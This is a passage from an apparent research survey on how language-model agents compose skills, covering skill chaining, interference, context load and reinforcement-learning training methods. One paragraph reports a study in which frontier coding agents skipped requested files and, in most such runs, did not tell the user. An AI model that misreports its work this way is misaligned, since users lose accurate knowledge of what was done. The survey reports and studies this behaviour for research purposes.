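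Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, carry the definition over to language model agents. Each skill has a condition for when it applies, a policy, a termination condition and an interface. The interface gives the skill a name, inputs and outputs so that the agent or another skill can call it. The policy may be program code, written instructions or a trained controller. Unlike a skill, a tool makes no decisions of its own, and a plan usually serves only one task. *Skill-Pro* (2026) writes all the conditions in ordinary language. One of its skills applies at the start of a task, when the agent has no feedback yet.

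Composition happens at several levels. At the lowest level, single steps form skills. *CIPO* (2026) found recurring patterns of tool calls in successful runs on the tool-use benchmark Toolathlon, which suggests that the calls within a run are related. These patterns aren't yet evidence that the agent reuses skills, because an agent that had learned each task separately would also produce similar patterns on similar tasks.

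Skills also combine to reach larger subgoals. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, deploying a web application involves setting up a database, configuring a server and running tests. Setting up the database involves running a script that creates or changes its tables. An agent that plans at the upper level can choose among a few skills instead of thousands of commands.

The core abilities of an agent that Liu and colleagues list, such as planning and tool use, can combine even within one decision. Before the traveller's agent books a hotel, it has to read the price from a search result, subtract it from the budget and check that a train is still affordable. Each step uses the result of the one before, but the environment doesn't change between steps, so no error message will alert the agent to a mistake.

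### What each part must leave for the next

Two skills that work well separately may fail in sequence. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of this field, states that a sequence succeeds only if each skill ends in a state from which the next can achieve its subgoal.

Suppose two skills each succeed 95% of the time when they start in suitable states. In sequence, they should both succeed about 90% of the time. But if the first skill's successes leave a suitable state for the second only 80% of the time, the rate falls to about 72% (0.95 × 0.80 × 0.95). Testing the two skills separately would not reveal this problem.

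*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) points out that a skill may stop because it has achieved its purpose, run out of time or failed. An agent that starts the next skill whenever the last one stops will sometimes proceed without the result it needs. A skill therefore needs a check on its result as well as a rule for stopping. *SkillOps* (2026) includes this check in each skill's description, along with what the skill requires, what it produces and its known ways of failing.

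A skill can pass its own check and still cause a later skill to fail. *SCALAR* (2026) checks that a skill has achieved its goal, but only assumes that it has used no more resources than expected. A skill that makes a tool could pass the check after using all the wood that the next skill needs. To avoid this, *SCALAR* can train skills in sequence, so that a later failure lowers the reward of the skill that caused it.

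Another method, called skill chaining, builds the sequence backwards. The first skill trained learns to reach the goal from nearby states, the second learns to reach those states, and so on until the chain covers the starting point. Each skill is therefore trained to end where the one that runs after it can begin. *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (2026) describes several ways to connect separately trained robot skills when one ends in a state where the other can't begin. One is to train an extra skill to bridge the gap, and another is to train the later skill from the states where the earlier one actually ends.

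In software, the condition between two parts may not be written down anywhere. Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, give the example of a shop whose program reads prices from a database. One edit adds a cache, which keeps a copy of each price after the first lookup so that later lookups are faster. It also changes the existing update function so that the function deletes the copy whenever a price changes. Another edit, written without knowledge of the cache, adds a function that updates many prices at once, directly in the database. Each edit works alone, but together they produce this:

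| Event | Price in database | Price in cache | Price shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer looks up an item | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The shop runs the bulk update | 80 | 100 | – |
| A customer looks up the item again | 80 | 100 | 100 |

The cache works only if every function that changes a price also deletes the old copy. The bulk update breaks that rule, which didn't exist in the original program its author started from. The edits touch different lines, so the merge software reports no conflict. Two agents wrote these edits, but a single agent could make the same mistake if the first edit had dropped out of its context.

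No one knows how often this happens in practice. Xia and colleagues could produce such failures almost whenever they tried in tasks they built for the purpose, but found only one in 834 runs on tasks drawn from real changes that had already passed human review.

### Policies trained end to end

Options are a way for people to describe behaviour, and a trained network may contain nothing that corresponds to them. Developers train a language model as a whole, without giving it a list of skills with initiation sets. If its abilities are spread across the network and mixed together, dividing its behaviour into parts may describe only what an observer sees.

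Parts can form without anyone designing them. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict the behaviour of agents that visit coloured locations in a set order. The agents either moved through a grid world or were simulated four-legged robots. The training data didn't include labels for where an agent was heading, but in the grid world a simple classifier could still identify the agent's current subgoal from the network's internal activity.

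The researchers then trained a small add-on for each subgoal to steer the network's internal activity towards it. Without changing the network itself, they could guide the agent through longer routes by switching on the add-ons in the right order, including orders that never appeared in training. A further version discovered the subgoals without labels and learned when to switch from one to the next, much as a termination condition does.

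This only partly answers the objection. The researchers had built the tasks out of separate subgoals, so there were clean parts to find, and they needed an added controller to recombine them. The network had something that could serve as parts, but the experiment doesn't show that it would recombine them unaided.

Other work suggests that cleanly separated parts may be unusual. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) proposes that conventional training tends to produce "fractured entangled" representations, where a network stores one regularity in several unconnected pieces and mixes features that should be independent. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) suggests this happens because representations with clean parts are rare among all those that solve a given problem. The main visual evidence for this view comes from networks that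 each output a single image, which are very different from language model agents.

The objection is therefore serious for claims about what is inside a model, but it matters less for claims about behaviour. If an agent passes tests like Evans's across many new combinations, it can recombine what it has learned, however untidy the network is.

### When the best parts make a worse whole

Composition can also fail because each part does its own job too well. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* shows this with a robot that has to leave a room to reach a goal in the next one. The room has two doors, and the goal is 2 moves from the upper door and 6 from the lower one.

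Suppose the robot stands 1 move from the lower door and 3 from the upper. A skill that leaves the room as quickly as possible takes the lower door, and the whole trip takes 1 + 6 = 7 moves. Going through the upper door would take 3 + 2 = 5. Each skill, leaving the room and walking to the goal, uses the fewest moves for its own part of the trip, but the combined route is longer than it needs to be.

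To fix this, we can give the first skill a penalty of 2 moves for the upper door and 6 for the lower, so that it picks the right one. But someone has to know those values, and they change whenever the goal moves. Taking the next step into account improves the result on this task but makes the skill harder to reuse elsewhere.

A spending limit has the same effect as the two doors, as in the example of the traveller's central hotel. The agent has to give each part information about the whole task, such as the remaining budget, and sometimes has to change course midway. Sutton and colleagues showed that an agent can do better than its original plan if it is allowed to interrupt an option early.

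The agent's behaviour can still be composed of parts, just as the robot's best route still consists of leaving one room and crossing another. But it is wrong to assume that each part can be perfected in isolation.

### What is intrinsic to agentic tasks

Some tasks need hardly any composition. In *Hierarchical principles of embodied reinforcement learning*, Eppe, Gumbsch and colleagues (2020) observe that catching a ball is usually a pure reaction, in which what the catcher sees leads directly to a movement. They contrast this with a crow that used a stick to pull a stone out of a tube, then used the stone to release food. The crow had used sticks as tools before but had never faced this puzzle. An agent that answers a question with one obvious search is more like the ball catcher than the crow.

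So agentic behaviour isn't intrinsically compositional in every sense. The chaining claim is true of every agent that takes more than one step, but only because it is true of any process in time. Whether the reuse claim is true may vary between models, and between skills within the same model.

The recombination claim holds in a limited form. When tasks are long and varied enough, and many different steps can sensibly follow one another, an agent will keep meeting combinations it hasn't practised. Such tasks therefore require composition, however the agent works internally. Tests like Evans's are needed to find out whether a given model can do it.

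## What happens when mastered skills are combined

Developers often test an agent's abilities one at a time, but an agent can pass all of those tests and still fail a task that needs several of the abilities together. Part of the drop in performance occurs because more steps give more chances to fail. Experiments that control for this show a further drop, whose causes vary with the kind of combination.

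### The compositionality gap

Press and colleagues (2022) introduced a measure called the compositionality gap. It covers only the composed questions whose parts a model answers correctly, and gives the share of them that the model gets wrong as a whole:

gap = (every part right, whole wrong) / (every part right)

For example, to name the city where the composer of *The Magic Flute* was born, a model has to know that Mozart wrote it and that Mozart was born in Salzburg. Suppose a model gets both parts right for 80 of 100 such questions but answers the combined question correctly for only 60 of those 80. The gap is the share it misses despite knowing both facts, which is 20/80, or 25%. The other 20 questions don't count because the model lacked at least one fact.

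An unreliable model can show a gap even if it has no trouble combining facts. Suppose each attempt to recall a fact has an independent 90% chance of success. After answering both parts correctly, the model has to recall both facts again for the composed question, and it succeeds 81% of the time, which produces a gap of 19%.

Other early studies looked at longer chains. According to *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues, 2026), Dziri and colleagues (2023) argued that models match solution patterns from their training instead of learning systematic procedures. Furuta and colleagues (2023) studied agents by joining simple web tasks into longer ones. All this work predates reasoning models, so its scores are a poor guide to current systems.

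Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) later found one specific way in which combining fails, in tests on mostly older open models. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, they taught models two operations through examples in the prompt. An asterisk before two words means "give the opposites", so "* Dry Lie" becomes "Wet Stand". A hash sign after them means "swap", so "Sad Less #" becomes "Less Sad". With both signs, "* Rich Humble #" should become "Proud Poor".

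Adding examples of the combined task to the prompt raised accuracy, but adding examples of the single operations lowered it. Llama-13B's average accuracy fell by 7.5% when the number of examples per operation rose from 2 to 30. The models often carried out only one of the operations, and did so more often when the prompt contained more examples of it. They apparently matched the symbols in the question to examples with the same symbols, without identifying that the question required both operations.

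### Several questions in one prompt

To rule out unreliability on individual questions, Li and colleagues gave each model every question by itself three times and kept only the ones it answered correctly each time. They then put several of these questions into one prompt, with their wording unchanged, and had the model answer them in order. The questions came from eight datasets, including GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

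A model can answer a question correctly three times partly by luck. If it has an 80% chance of being right each time, it passes this filter about half the time. The researchers therefore measured accuracy on single questions again in separate runs and used that as the baseline.

When a prompt contained ten science questions, Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points on questions it had answered correctly three times out of three. The seven open models in the study also lost accuracy on the science questions. Accuracy fell on six of the eight datasets. The other two needed little reasoning, and most models did slightly better on them with several questions at once.

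Independent errors can't explain these losses. Compounding lowers the chance of answering all ten questions correctly, but it doesn't change the accuracy on each question, which is what Li and colleagues measured.

The questions were also unrelated, so a wrong answer couldn't cause an error in a later one by serving as its input. The models didn't run out of context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle, either. Most responses filled less than a quarter of it.

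### Less thought for each question

The models did, however, think less about each question when there were more of them. If T(1) is the number of thinking tokens that a model spends on a question alone and T(k) the number it spends on the same question in a group of k, the results roughly follow

T(k) / T(1) ≈ kᵐ

with a median m of −0.54 across the open models and datasets. A question in a group of three then gets 55% of its usual tokens, and one in a group of ten gets 10⁻⁰·⁵⁴, or about 29%. Ten questions together get only 2.9 times the thinking that one gets alone, although nobody told the models to save tokens.

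The exponent varies a lot between models. The median for Qwen3.8-27B, the newest open model tested, was −0.15, which leaves 71% of the thinking in a group of ten. For a small Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, it was −0.68, which leaves 21%. Li and colleagues did not measure an exponent for Claude Opus 5, the model that lost 7 points, so the 29% figure doesn't describe it.

The model's reasoning shrank by about the same share on questions that normally take long reasoning as on those that take short reasoning, but accuracy fell more on the long-reasoning questions. The researchers think this is because short reasoning usually contains more than the question needs. Suppose one question normally gets 1,000 tokens of reasoning and needs 250, while another gets 8,000 and needs 6,000. If both are cut to 29% of their usual length, the first still has enough with 290 tokens,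 but the second gets only about 2,300, so the model answers it incorrectly.

Li and colleagues tested whether shorter thinking alone could cause the loss. They gave the model one question at a time and cut off its thinking at roughly the length it had used for that question in a group. Accuracy fell in the same pattern, with the largest losses on questions that normally get long reasoning, so insufficient thinking can produce such losses even with no other question in the prompt. The test can't show how much of the original loss shorter thinking explains, because cutting the thinking off abruptly lowered accuracy more than when models shortened it themselves.

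A comparison between models supports the same conclusion. The table gives results for all the GPQA-Diamond questions, including those a model doesn't solve reliably, posed one at a time and in random groups of six.

| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy in groups of six | Change in tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.5% | 88.7% | −18% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 83.2% | 79.2% | −36% |
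| Qwen3-8B | 58.7% | 53.4% | −67% |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.5% | 51.8% | −67% |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 66.7% | 56.4% | −68% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on R1's reasoning | 60.8% | 48.1% | −74% |
| Llama-8B, trained on R1's reasoning | 47.7% | 32.1% | −76% |
| Qwen-7B, trained on R1's reasoning | 49.1% | 23.6% | −80% |

The more a model shortened its output, the more accuracy it lost. The eight models also differ in size and training, so the comparison can't establish the cause. The effect was real but modest for the strongest model, Claude Opus 5, which lost 0.9 points here, compared with about 7 in the main experiment. The groups here were smaller, and the set includes questions that Claude often gets wrong anyway, which have less accuracy to lose.

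Different models lose accuracy on different questions when the questions are grouped. Within one model, a question's loss at one group size correlated strongly with its loss at another (0.81), but the correlation between models was only 0.24. Li and colleagues used this stability within a model to put robust questions in large groups and fragile ones in small groups or alone, which cut token use by 43% on average with no loss of accuracy. With Claude Opus 5, token use on science questions fell by 24% and accuracy by 0.4 points. The method requires testing each question in advance. A simple predictor that used only a question's text saved almost no tokens with Claude and lowered its accuracy by 2 points.

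All of this is static reasoning, with no environment. Li and colleagues suggest that an agent may likewise give a hard step too little thought when its context is full of other work, but they didn't test agents. Some behaviour of coding agents is consistent with their suggestion. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 frontier agents to review collections of code or documents. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent left some of the requested files unopened, and in about four out of five of those runs it didn't tell the user. Agents missed planted defects almost twice as often in the runs with these misleading reports as in runs where they opened every file. An agent might skip files because it misjudges how much effort the job needs or because it loses track of the list, and these figures fit both explanations.

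### When one part works on another's result

In a real project, the parts depend on one another. *HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) presents 32 everyday projects, collected from people with varied backgrounds and set in a simulated world with 70 web applications. Later stages use decisions, computed values and files from earlier ones, and a project can take thousands of steps. The strongest model fully completed 31.5% of the subtasks with a minimal harness and 38.5% with a fuller one. No combination of model and harness finished a whole project.

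That last result is less bad than it sounds. An agent with a 38.5% chance of completing each subtask, independently of the others, would finish a project of five subtasks less than 1% of the time. It would probably finish none of 32 such projects, even if combining the subtasks did no harm.

Agents did substantially worse on some HandsOffBench subtasks inside a complete project than on the same subtasks run separately with identical scoring. This comparison is more informative than one between benchmarks because it holds the work constant. In *ShellBench* (Ewington-Pitsos, 2026), for example, GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of its attempts at 100 separate everyday tasks, but those tasks may be easier than HandsOffBench's.

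When a subtask is part of a project rather than a standalone task, the agent already has a long history and must work with whatever it produced earlier, including mistakes. Its result can also be correct for the subtask but unsuitable for a later one. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a robot that grasps a bottle well enough to fetch it, but in a way that makes pouring difficult.

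In *DeliverBench*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) show what happens to such mistakes in office work. They worked with 13 experts to rebuild 11 professional projects, with 150 subtasks in total, from real materials in fields such as finance, law and drug safety. The agent keeps its own files from one subtask to the next, and nobody replaces a faulty file with a correct one. New documents and client feedback arrive along the way.

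Claude Opus 5 scored highest of seven systems, with 65.0 out of 100 on the final package and an average of 79.8 on the separate subtasks. Half of its subtasks reached 90 points. Every system scored 11.3 to 18.5 points lower on the final package than on its subtasks. This gap doesn't directly measure how much the work deteriorated, because the final score also covers requirements that no single subtask has, such as agreement between files. A serious enough fault can also reduce a project's final score to zero.

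In two individual cases, a model contradicted itself in different parts of its work. In a financial review, new information corrected a payment from 48.415 million yuan to 42.492 million. GLM 5.2 entered the right amount in a note about the change but left the old one in the schedule used for later calculations. In an audit, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote in its summary that it couldn't verify whether the records were complete, but still described them as complete in its detailed worksheet.

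In that audit project, all seven systems addressed the review comments where the comments directly applied. Only four passed the check on whether the changes had reached the other affected work, and only one passed the check on whether a reader could trace the changes across the files. Later files copy errors from earlier ones, so an agent correcting an error has to find every place that used the old value. Checking that the files agree isn't enough, since they may all contain the same wrong number.

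Errors in one subtask don't always spread to later ones. In a forensic project, Claude Opus 5 failed to submit a workbook of transactions and scored zero on that subtask. During the next subtask, it found that the file was missing and rebuilt it, with 3,327 rows, from data it had kept. It finished with 84.1 points, the highest score on that project.

These are examples, and Liu and colleagues don't report how often an early error causes a later one. To measure that, one could stop the agent partway through a project, replace its earlier files with correct ones, and let it continue. The improvement over an ordinary run would be how much inherited errors had lowered the agent's performance.

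### Skills that disturb one another

One skill can also prevent another from working, even if neither makes a mistake alone. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) studies this in language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The skills are soft prompts, blocks of learned numbers that go in front of the input in place of written instructions. The model stays the same, so one can add, remove or exchange individual skills.

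For example, one skill shifts a row of digits to the left, turning 26647378 into 66473782. Another swaps neighbouring digits, turning 66473782 into 66747328. The experimenters put both blocks in front of the first number and asked for the final result in a single call to the model. For comparison, they made two calls, feeding the output of the first skill into the second. They did the same with skills that edit a name or a total in a record.

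No model averaged more than 7.6% accuracy in one call, compared with 88.2% to 100% in two calls. The agent's usual problem of choosing and ordering skills can't explain this gap, because the experimenters supplied both the skills and the order.

Two calls also allow more computation and let the model write down the intermediate result, so the gap may partly reflect the difficulty of doing two steps without written work. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same models had a median accuracy of 100%, in either order, when they combined a new digit skill with an operation they had met while learning that skill.

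Further experiments tried to separate interference from the effect of adding anything to the input. The researchers first retrained the digit skills to tolerate irrelevant insertions. They then placed either another trained skill or a random block of the same length and scale between a skill and its input. In 25 and 23 of the 27 pairs in the two smaller Qwen models, the first skill usually kept working with the random block but not with the other trained skill. This contrast was much rarer in the other two models, where the random block often disrupted the first skill too. Interference from the content of a skill is therefore well supported for two models and uncertain for the others.

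In those same two Qwen models, training a skill alongside a fixed partner block raised median combined accuracy to 98.0% and 95.3%. Replacing the partner with another block, which had learned the same operation separately and scored at least 90% alone, reduced combined accuracy to 12.7% and 0.5%. Two blocks that each perform the same operation well alone are therefore not necessarily interchangeable.

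Adjusting a skill to work in combination with another can make it worse on its own. When the researchers adjusted one skill using eight examples of the combined task, its median accuracy when used alone fell to between 0.9% and 23.0%, depending on the model and setting. Training on the original task at the same time kept that accuracy between 88.9% and 99.0%, though this used twice as many examples.

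Most agents use written instructions, which combine better than soft prompts. When the skills were instructions with worked examples, the 7-billion-parameter model came within 10 points of its two-call accuracy on 17 of 29 pairs of record edits. It did well on 16 of the 18 pairs in which the skills changed different fields. But in ten pairs the skills interfered with each other, including all six in which the order of the edits mattered. The models were small and had to answer without written reasoning, so the percentages don't apply to a current agent.

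Frontier agents show something similar on a larger scale. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* adds tools, skills or specialist agents to a harness in stages and retests tasks from earlier stages. Agents can fail at tasks they solved before, even though the model hasn't changed. In the worst case, adding specialist agents lowered the benchmark's measure of performance on old tasks by 34.7%. The additions might interfere with the old skills, distract the agent or make it harder to choose the right tool.

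### One context or several

If skills interfere with one another, an agent can run each one in a separate context. *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of using a written skill. Usually, the harness adds the skill's instructions to the agent's context, and the agent follows them there. Alternatively, the harness gives the instructions and the necessary input to a subagent, which works in a fresh context and returns only its result.

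The experiment used two sets of skills on 64 long tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark for agent skills. People wrote one set, which mostly described useful knowledge without specifying a skill's inputs or outputs. Language models generated the other set from records of successful attempts. Each of these skills included a procedure and a contract that stated the expected input and output. For example, one contract specifies the input as the location of a security report, a severity filter and the required columns, and the output as a list of records with eight named fields.

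For every model, loading human-written skills into the main context worked at least as well as using subagents. But with procedures and contracts, subagents did better, and smaller models gained the most. The contract plays the same role as an option's initiation set and termination condition, described in the previous section. The main agent uses the contract to decide when to hand over work and what to send along.

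A subagent can't see the conversation that led to its assignment. If the traveller's agent asks a subagent to find a hotel without mentioning the €300 limit, it may choose one that is too expensive. A single context is safer when the instructions are loose and the same decision depends on several skills.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues also lengthened the starting context by adding tools that the task didn't require. This lowered accuracy less with subagents than with skills in the main context. On more than 80% of tasks, subagents reduced the longest context that any one run of the stronger models had to handle. Using subagents took substantially more tokens in total, because the main agent has to repeat information to each one.

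The results don't show that the contracts alone made the difference, because the two sets of skills also differ in content, and the generated ones came from successful solutions to the same tasks. Someone would first have to work out how to divide a new project. A cleaner test would take one set of skills and remove only the statements of input and output.

### Four causes of failure

These experiments involve four causes that can produce the same symptom, an agent that can do the parts but not the whole.

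| Cause | What goes wrong | Experiment that comes closest to isolating it |
|---|---|---|
| Load | Extra material in the context lowers performance, even if it is irrelevant | Piriyakulkij and colleagues' unneeded tools |
| Dependence | A part receives a wrong or unsuitable result from an earlier part | None so far, though Chua compares the same subtasks inside and outside a project |
| Interference | One skill changes how another works | The random and exchanged blocks in *When Skills Fail to Compose* |
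| Misjudged effort | The model gives a part less thought than it needs | Li and colleagues' shortened thinking on single questions |

One cause can act through another. Putting ten questions in a prompt increases the load, and the model responds by thinking less about each. The single-question experiment separates the two by shortening the thinking without adding questions. Adding unneeded tools tests load less cleanly, because it also gives the agent more chances to pick the wrong tool. In Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task, which avoids that problem, models became less accurate as the history grew, even when every earlier answer in it was correct.

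The remedy depends on the cause. A fresh context reduces load, may restore the thinking that a hard step needs, and can keep the instructions of two skills apart. It doesn't help with dependence between steps, because a subagent that receives the wrong train fare will still calculate the wrong hotel budget.

Separating load from dependence would take four versions of the same subtask:

| | The agent's own earlier files | Correct earlier files |
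|---|---|---|
| Full history in the context | An ordinary project | Load without inherited errors |
| Fresh context | Inherited errors without load | The subtask alone |

HandsOffBench compares performance on subtasks within an ordinary project with performance on subtasks alone. If giving the agent correct files while keeping its history restored most of the performance lost within the project, developers should focus on checking results before an agent builds on them. If a fresh context restored it even with the agent's own files, they should focus on what the harness keeps in the context.

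## How models are trained to reason and act together

A better harness can fix some of these failures, but others come from what the model has learned. A language model first learns to predict text, and little of that text shows anyone using tools step by step. Developers then train it further, either on single answers or on whole trajectories.

When a model is trained on single answers, it reads a prompt, writes an answer and learns from the answer's score. If the prompt already contains both of Alice's prices, this training can improve how the model adds them, but not how it chooses search words or decides to stop, because it never makes those choices. When a model is trained on trajectories, it acts, the environment's responses enter its context, and the score covers the whole attempt.

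The trajectories can come from a teacher or from the model itself. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates a teacher, usually a stronger model, by learning to predict each token the teacher wrote. This is simple and stable, but the model practises only on histories the teacher produced. If it later makes a mistake the teacher never made, it has to continue from an unfamiliar history. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts and learns from the results, so it also practises continuing after its own mistakes. Many developers start with imitation and then switch to reinforcement learning.

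### One update, step by step

Suppose the task is to find out what Alice spent. One update in reinforcement learning works like this:

1. The harness starts several copies of the task, and the current model attempts each one. The attempts differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random.
2. A scoring program gives each attempt a reward, such as 1 for the answer "25 dollars" and 0 for anything else.
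3. The training program computes each attempt's advantage, a number that is positive if the attempt did better than the others and negative if it did worse.
4. The program changes the model's parameters so that the tokens the model wrote in better attempts become more probable, and those in worse attempts less probable.
5. The updated model moves on to other tasks.

With G attempts, the program tries to increase

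J = (1/G) × Σᵢ Aᵢ × (1/nᵢ) × Σₜ mᵢₜ × log p(tokenᵢₜ | everything before it)

Here Aᵢ is the advantage of attempt i, and nᵢ is the number of tokens the model wrote in it. The mask mᵢₜ is 1 for tokens the model wrote and 0 for tokens from the environment. Most systems also limit how much the probabilities can change in one update.

The mask matters because observations can make up most of a trajectory. A search call may take 20 tokens, while the receipts it returns take 500. Without the mask, a successful attempt would train the model to produce those receipts, which might encourage it to invent search results instead of waiting for real ones. The receipts still influence the update because they are part of the context for the model's later tokens.

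Harnesses often store a trajectory as text, and converting that text back into tokens can produce different tokens from the ones the model generated. Training would then adjust the probabilities of tokens the model never chose. *T1* (2026), a recipe for training command-line agents, avoids this by storing the exact tokens. It also records which parts of the network processed each token and uses the same parts in training. Together, these changes reduced the mismatch between the log-probabilities in training and in use from 0.021 to 0.013.

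### Comparing attempts within a group

A common way to compute the advantage is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematics. It compares each reward with the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

| Rewards of four attempts | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |
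| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 for all |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 for all |

When only one attempt at a task succeeds, that success gets more weight than it would if two had succeeded. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing, so the most useful tasks are those it solves some of the time.

The standard deviation also indicates how fast the model should improve. If an attempt's probability grows in proportion to its advantage, the average reward grows in proportion to the average of r × A. That average is (1 + 0 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 0.5 in the first row and 1.73 / 4 ≈ 0.43 in the second, which equals the standard deviation in both rows. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tested this rule on 318 training runs, after setting its one constant from a single run. The predicted and actual gains had a correlation of 0.79.

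Long tasks are a problem for this method. If a model gets each step right 80% of the time and can't recover from errors, it completes a 20-step task about 1% of the time, and all eight attempts in a group fail about 91% of the time. With five steps, about 96% of groups contain both successes and failures. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* held the difficulty of the reasoning constant and found that shortening tasks made training more stable. Models trained on the shortened tasks also generalised better to longer versions.

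### Which steps deserve the credit

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. Suppose an agent finds Alice's ice cream receipt, repeats the same search, then finds the book receipt and answers correctly. The update makes the pointless repeat search more probable along with everything else. If another attempt finds both receipts but adds the amounts wrongly, the update makes its good searches less probable. Working out which steps caused the result is called credit assignment.

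Over many attempts, some of these errors cancel out. The rewards and penalties for pointless searches balance if those searches are equally common in successes and failures. But if they are more common in successes, training will encourage them even if they contributed nothing. This could happen if careful agents repeat searches and also add correctly.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) used the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, to study correlations between a model's traits and reward. Here, the equation relates the change in a trait to how strongly the trait correlates with reward. The experimenters trained a model on GSM8K with GRPO and tracked features of its internal activity. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether it became stronger or weaker, but not with how much it changed.

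*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that gives credit to single steps as well as whole attempts. It finds states that several attempts reached, such as the same page of an online store, and compares what followed each action taken there. Suppose three attempts reach the same page of mugs, and two click on the right mug while one clicks on the wrong one. The right click scores higher, and any pointless search before it does not affect the comparison. The method adds this step-level advantage to the one for the whole attempt. It beat GRPO by more than 12 percentage points on ALFWorld and more than 9 on WebShop, without extra attempts.

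Those two environments suit the method because attempts often return to the same rooms and pages. Two coding agents that have each made 40 edits are unlikely to have identical repositories, so the method would usually have no matching states to compare.

Another approach is to make the final score more detailed. *T1* rewards each attempt according to the number of checks it passes, so a failed attempt that passes seven checks earns a higher reward than one that passes two. The model can then learn from a group of attempts even if none fully succeeds, although the score still doesn't show which step went wrong. The full training method raised the share of tasks solved on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work, from 43.8% to 64.0%. The method includes several other changes, so the gain can't be attributed to the detailed score alone.

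### New combinations or familiar ones

Some researchers doubt that reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. The trained model succeeds more often on a single attempt, but its lead over the original model can shrink when both get many attempts per problem. This suggests that training only makes the model more likely to use strategies it already had.

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can learn to combine skills in this way. In the experiment, a skill is the ability to predict what a function does to a string of characters. For example, if f reverses a string and g doubles its last letter, f turns "abc" into "cba", and g(f("abc")) is "cbaa". The model first learned single functions through ordinary next-token training.

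Yuan and colleagues report that further training on single functions with reinforcement learning improved those skills but did not teach the model to combine them. Reinforcement learning on simple combinations did teach it to combine functions, including pairs it hadn't seen together and chains of more than two. The ability also carried over to a different task in which the model had learned only the single operations. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these effects.

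Other experiments also show that practising skills separately is not enough. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained with reinforcement learning on two separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on those skills, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improves single skills, while training on single skills helps much less with combined tasks.

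*Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of mathematics problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first. On three-part problems, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 69.4% after training on these two-part problems and 40.3% after training on the original ones. A model with 30 billion parameters scored 78.4% and 58.5%, respectively. Some of the gain may come from familiarity with the format, since three-part problems look much like two-part ones.

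*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a result that conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' findings. The problems it uses are chains of calculations in which each part uses the result of the one before. Although the model could do each part on its own, reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts helped only if the earlier supervised training had included some two-part chains.

How GRPO works may explain the conflict. If a model has never combined two calculations, it may fail every attempt at a chain of three to five, which makes all the advantages zero. Yuan and colleagues' model practised on simpler combinations, which it probably solved some of the time. Training a model with reinforcement learning on two-part chains, without supervised examples of them, would test this explanation. If the model learned to solve them, reinforcement learning could teach composition from scratch as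 long as the first combinations are easy enough.

The structure of a combination also affects how easily a model learns it. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The models generalised to more numbers and to arrangements they hadn't seen. They learned balanced expressions such as (8 − 2) × (5 + 1) before deeply nested ones, and remained unreliable on expressions nested to the right, such as 8 − (2 × (5 + 1)). This may be because a model writes from left to right and has to commit to "8 −" before it has worked out the rest.

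### When the tools change after training

These experiments all involve static reasoning. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested agents by changing their tools after training. They gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, a simulated database of places in Beijing and 12 tools for looking up details such as locations, phone numbers and ticket prices. Each task takes one to six steps. For example, to locate a place from its phone number, the agent uses the number to look up the place's name, then uses the name to look up its coordinates.

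The researchers trained one copy of the model by imitation and another with GRPO, on 6,050 tasks. The 880 test tasks used different places, with random strings for their names and phone numbers, so neither copy could answer from memory. Both copies scored almost perfectly as long as the tools worked as they had in training.

In one test, a tool that had multiplied a value by 0.5 now multiplied it by 0.1, and its description gave the new factor. The discounted price of a 60-yuan ticket was now 6 yuan, but an agent still using the old factor would answer 30. The agent trained with GRPO usually adapted, while the agent trained by imitation more often went back to the old factor. The GRPO agent also did better when a new tool could replace several old steps.

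Another test reversed the order in which the agents had to use two tools, so tool A now needed the output of tool B. Both agents did much worse and often acted as if the old order still applied, even though the descriptions included the new one.

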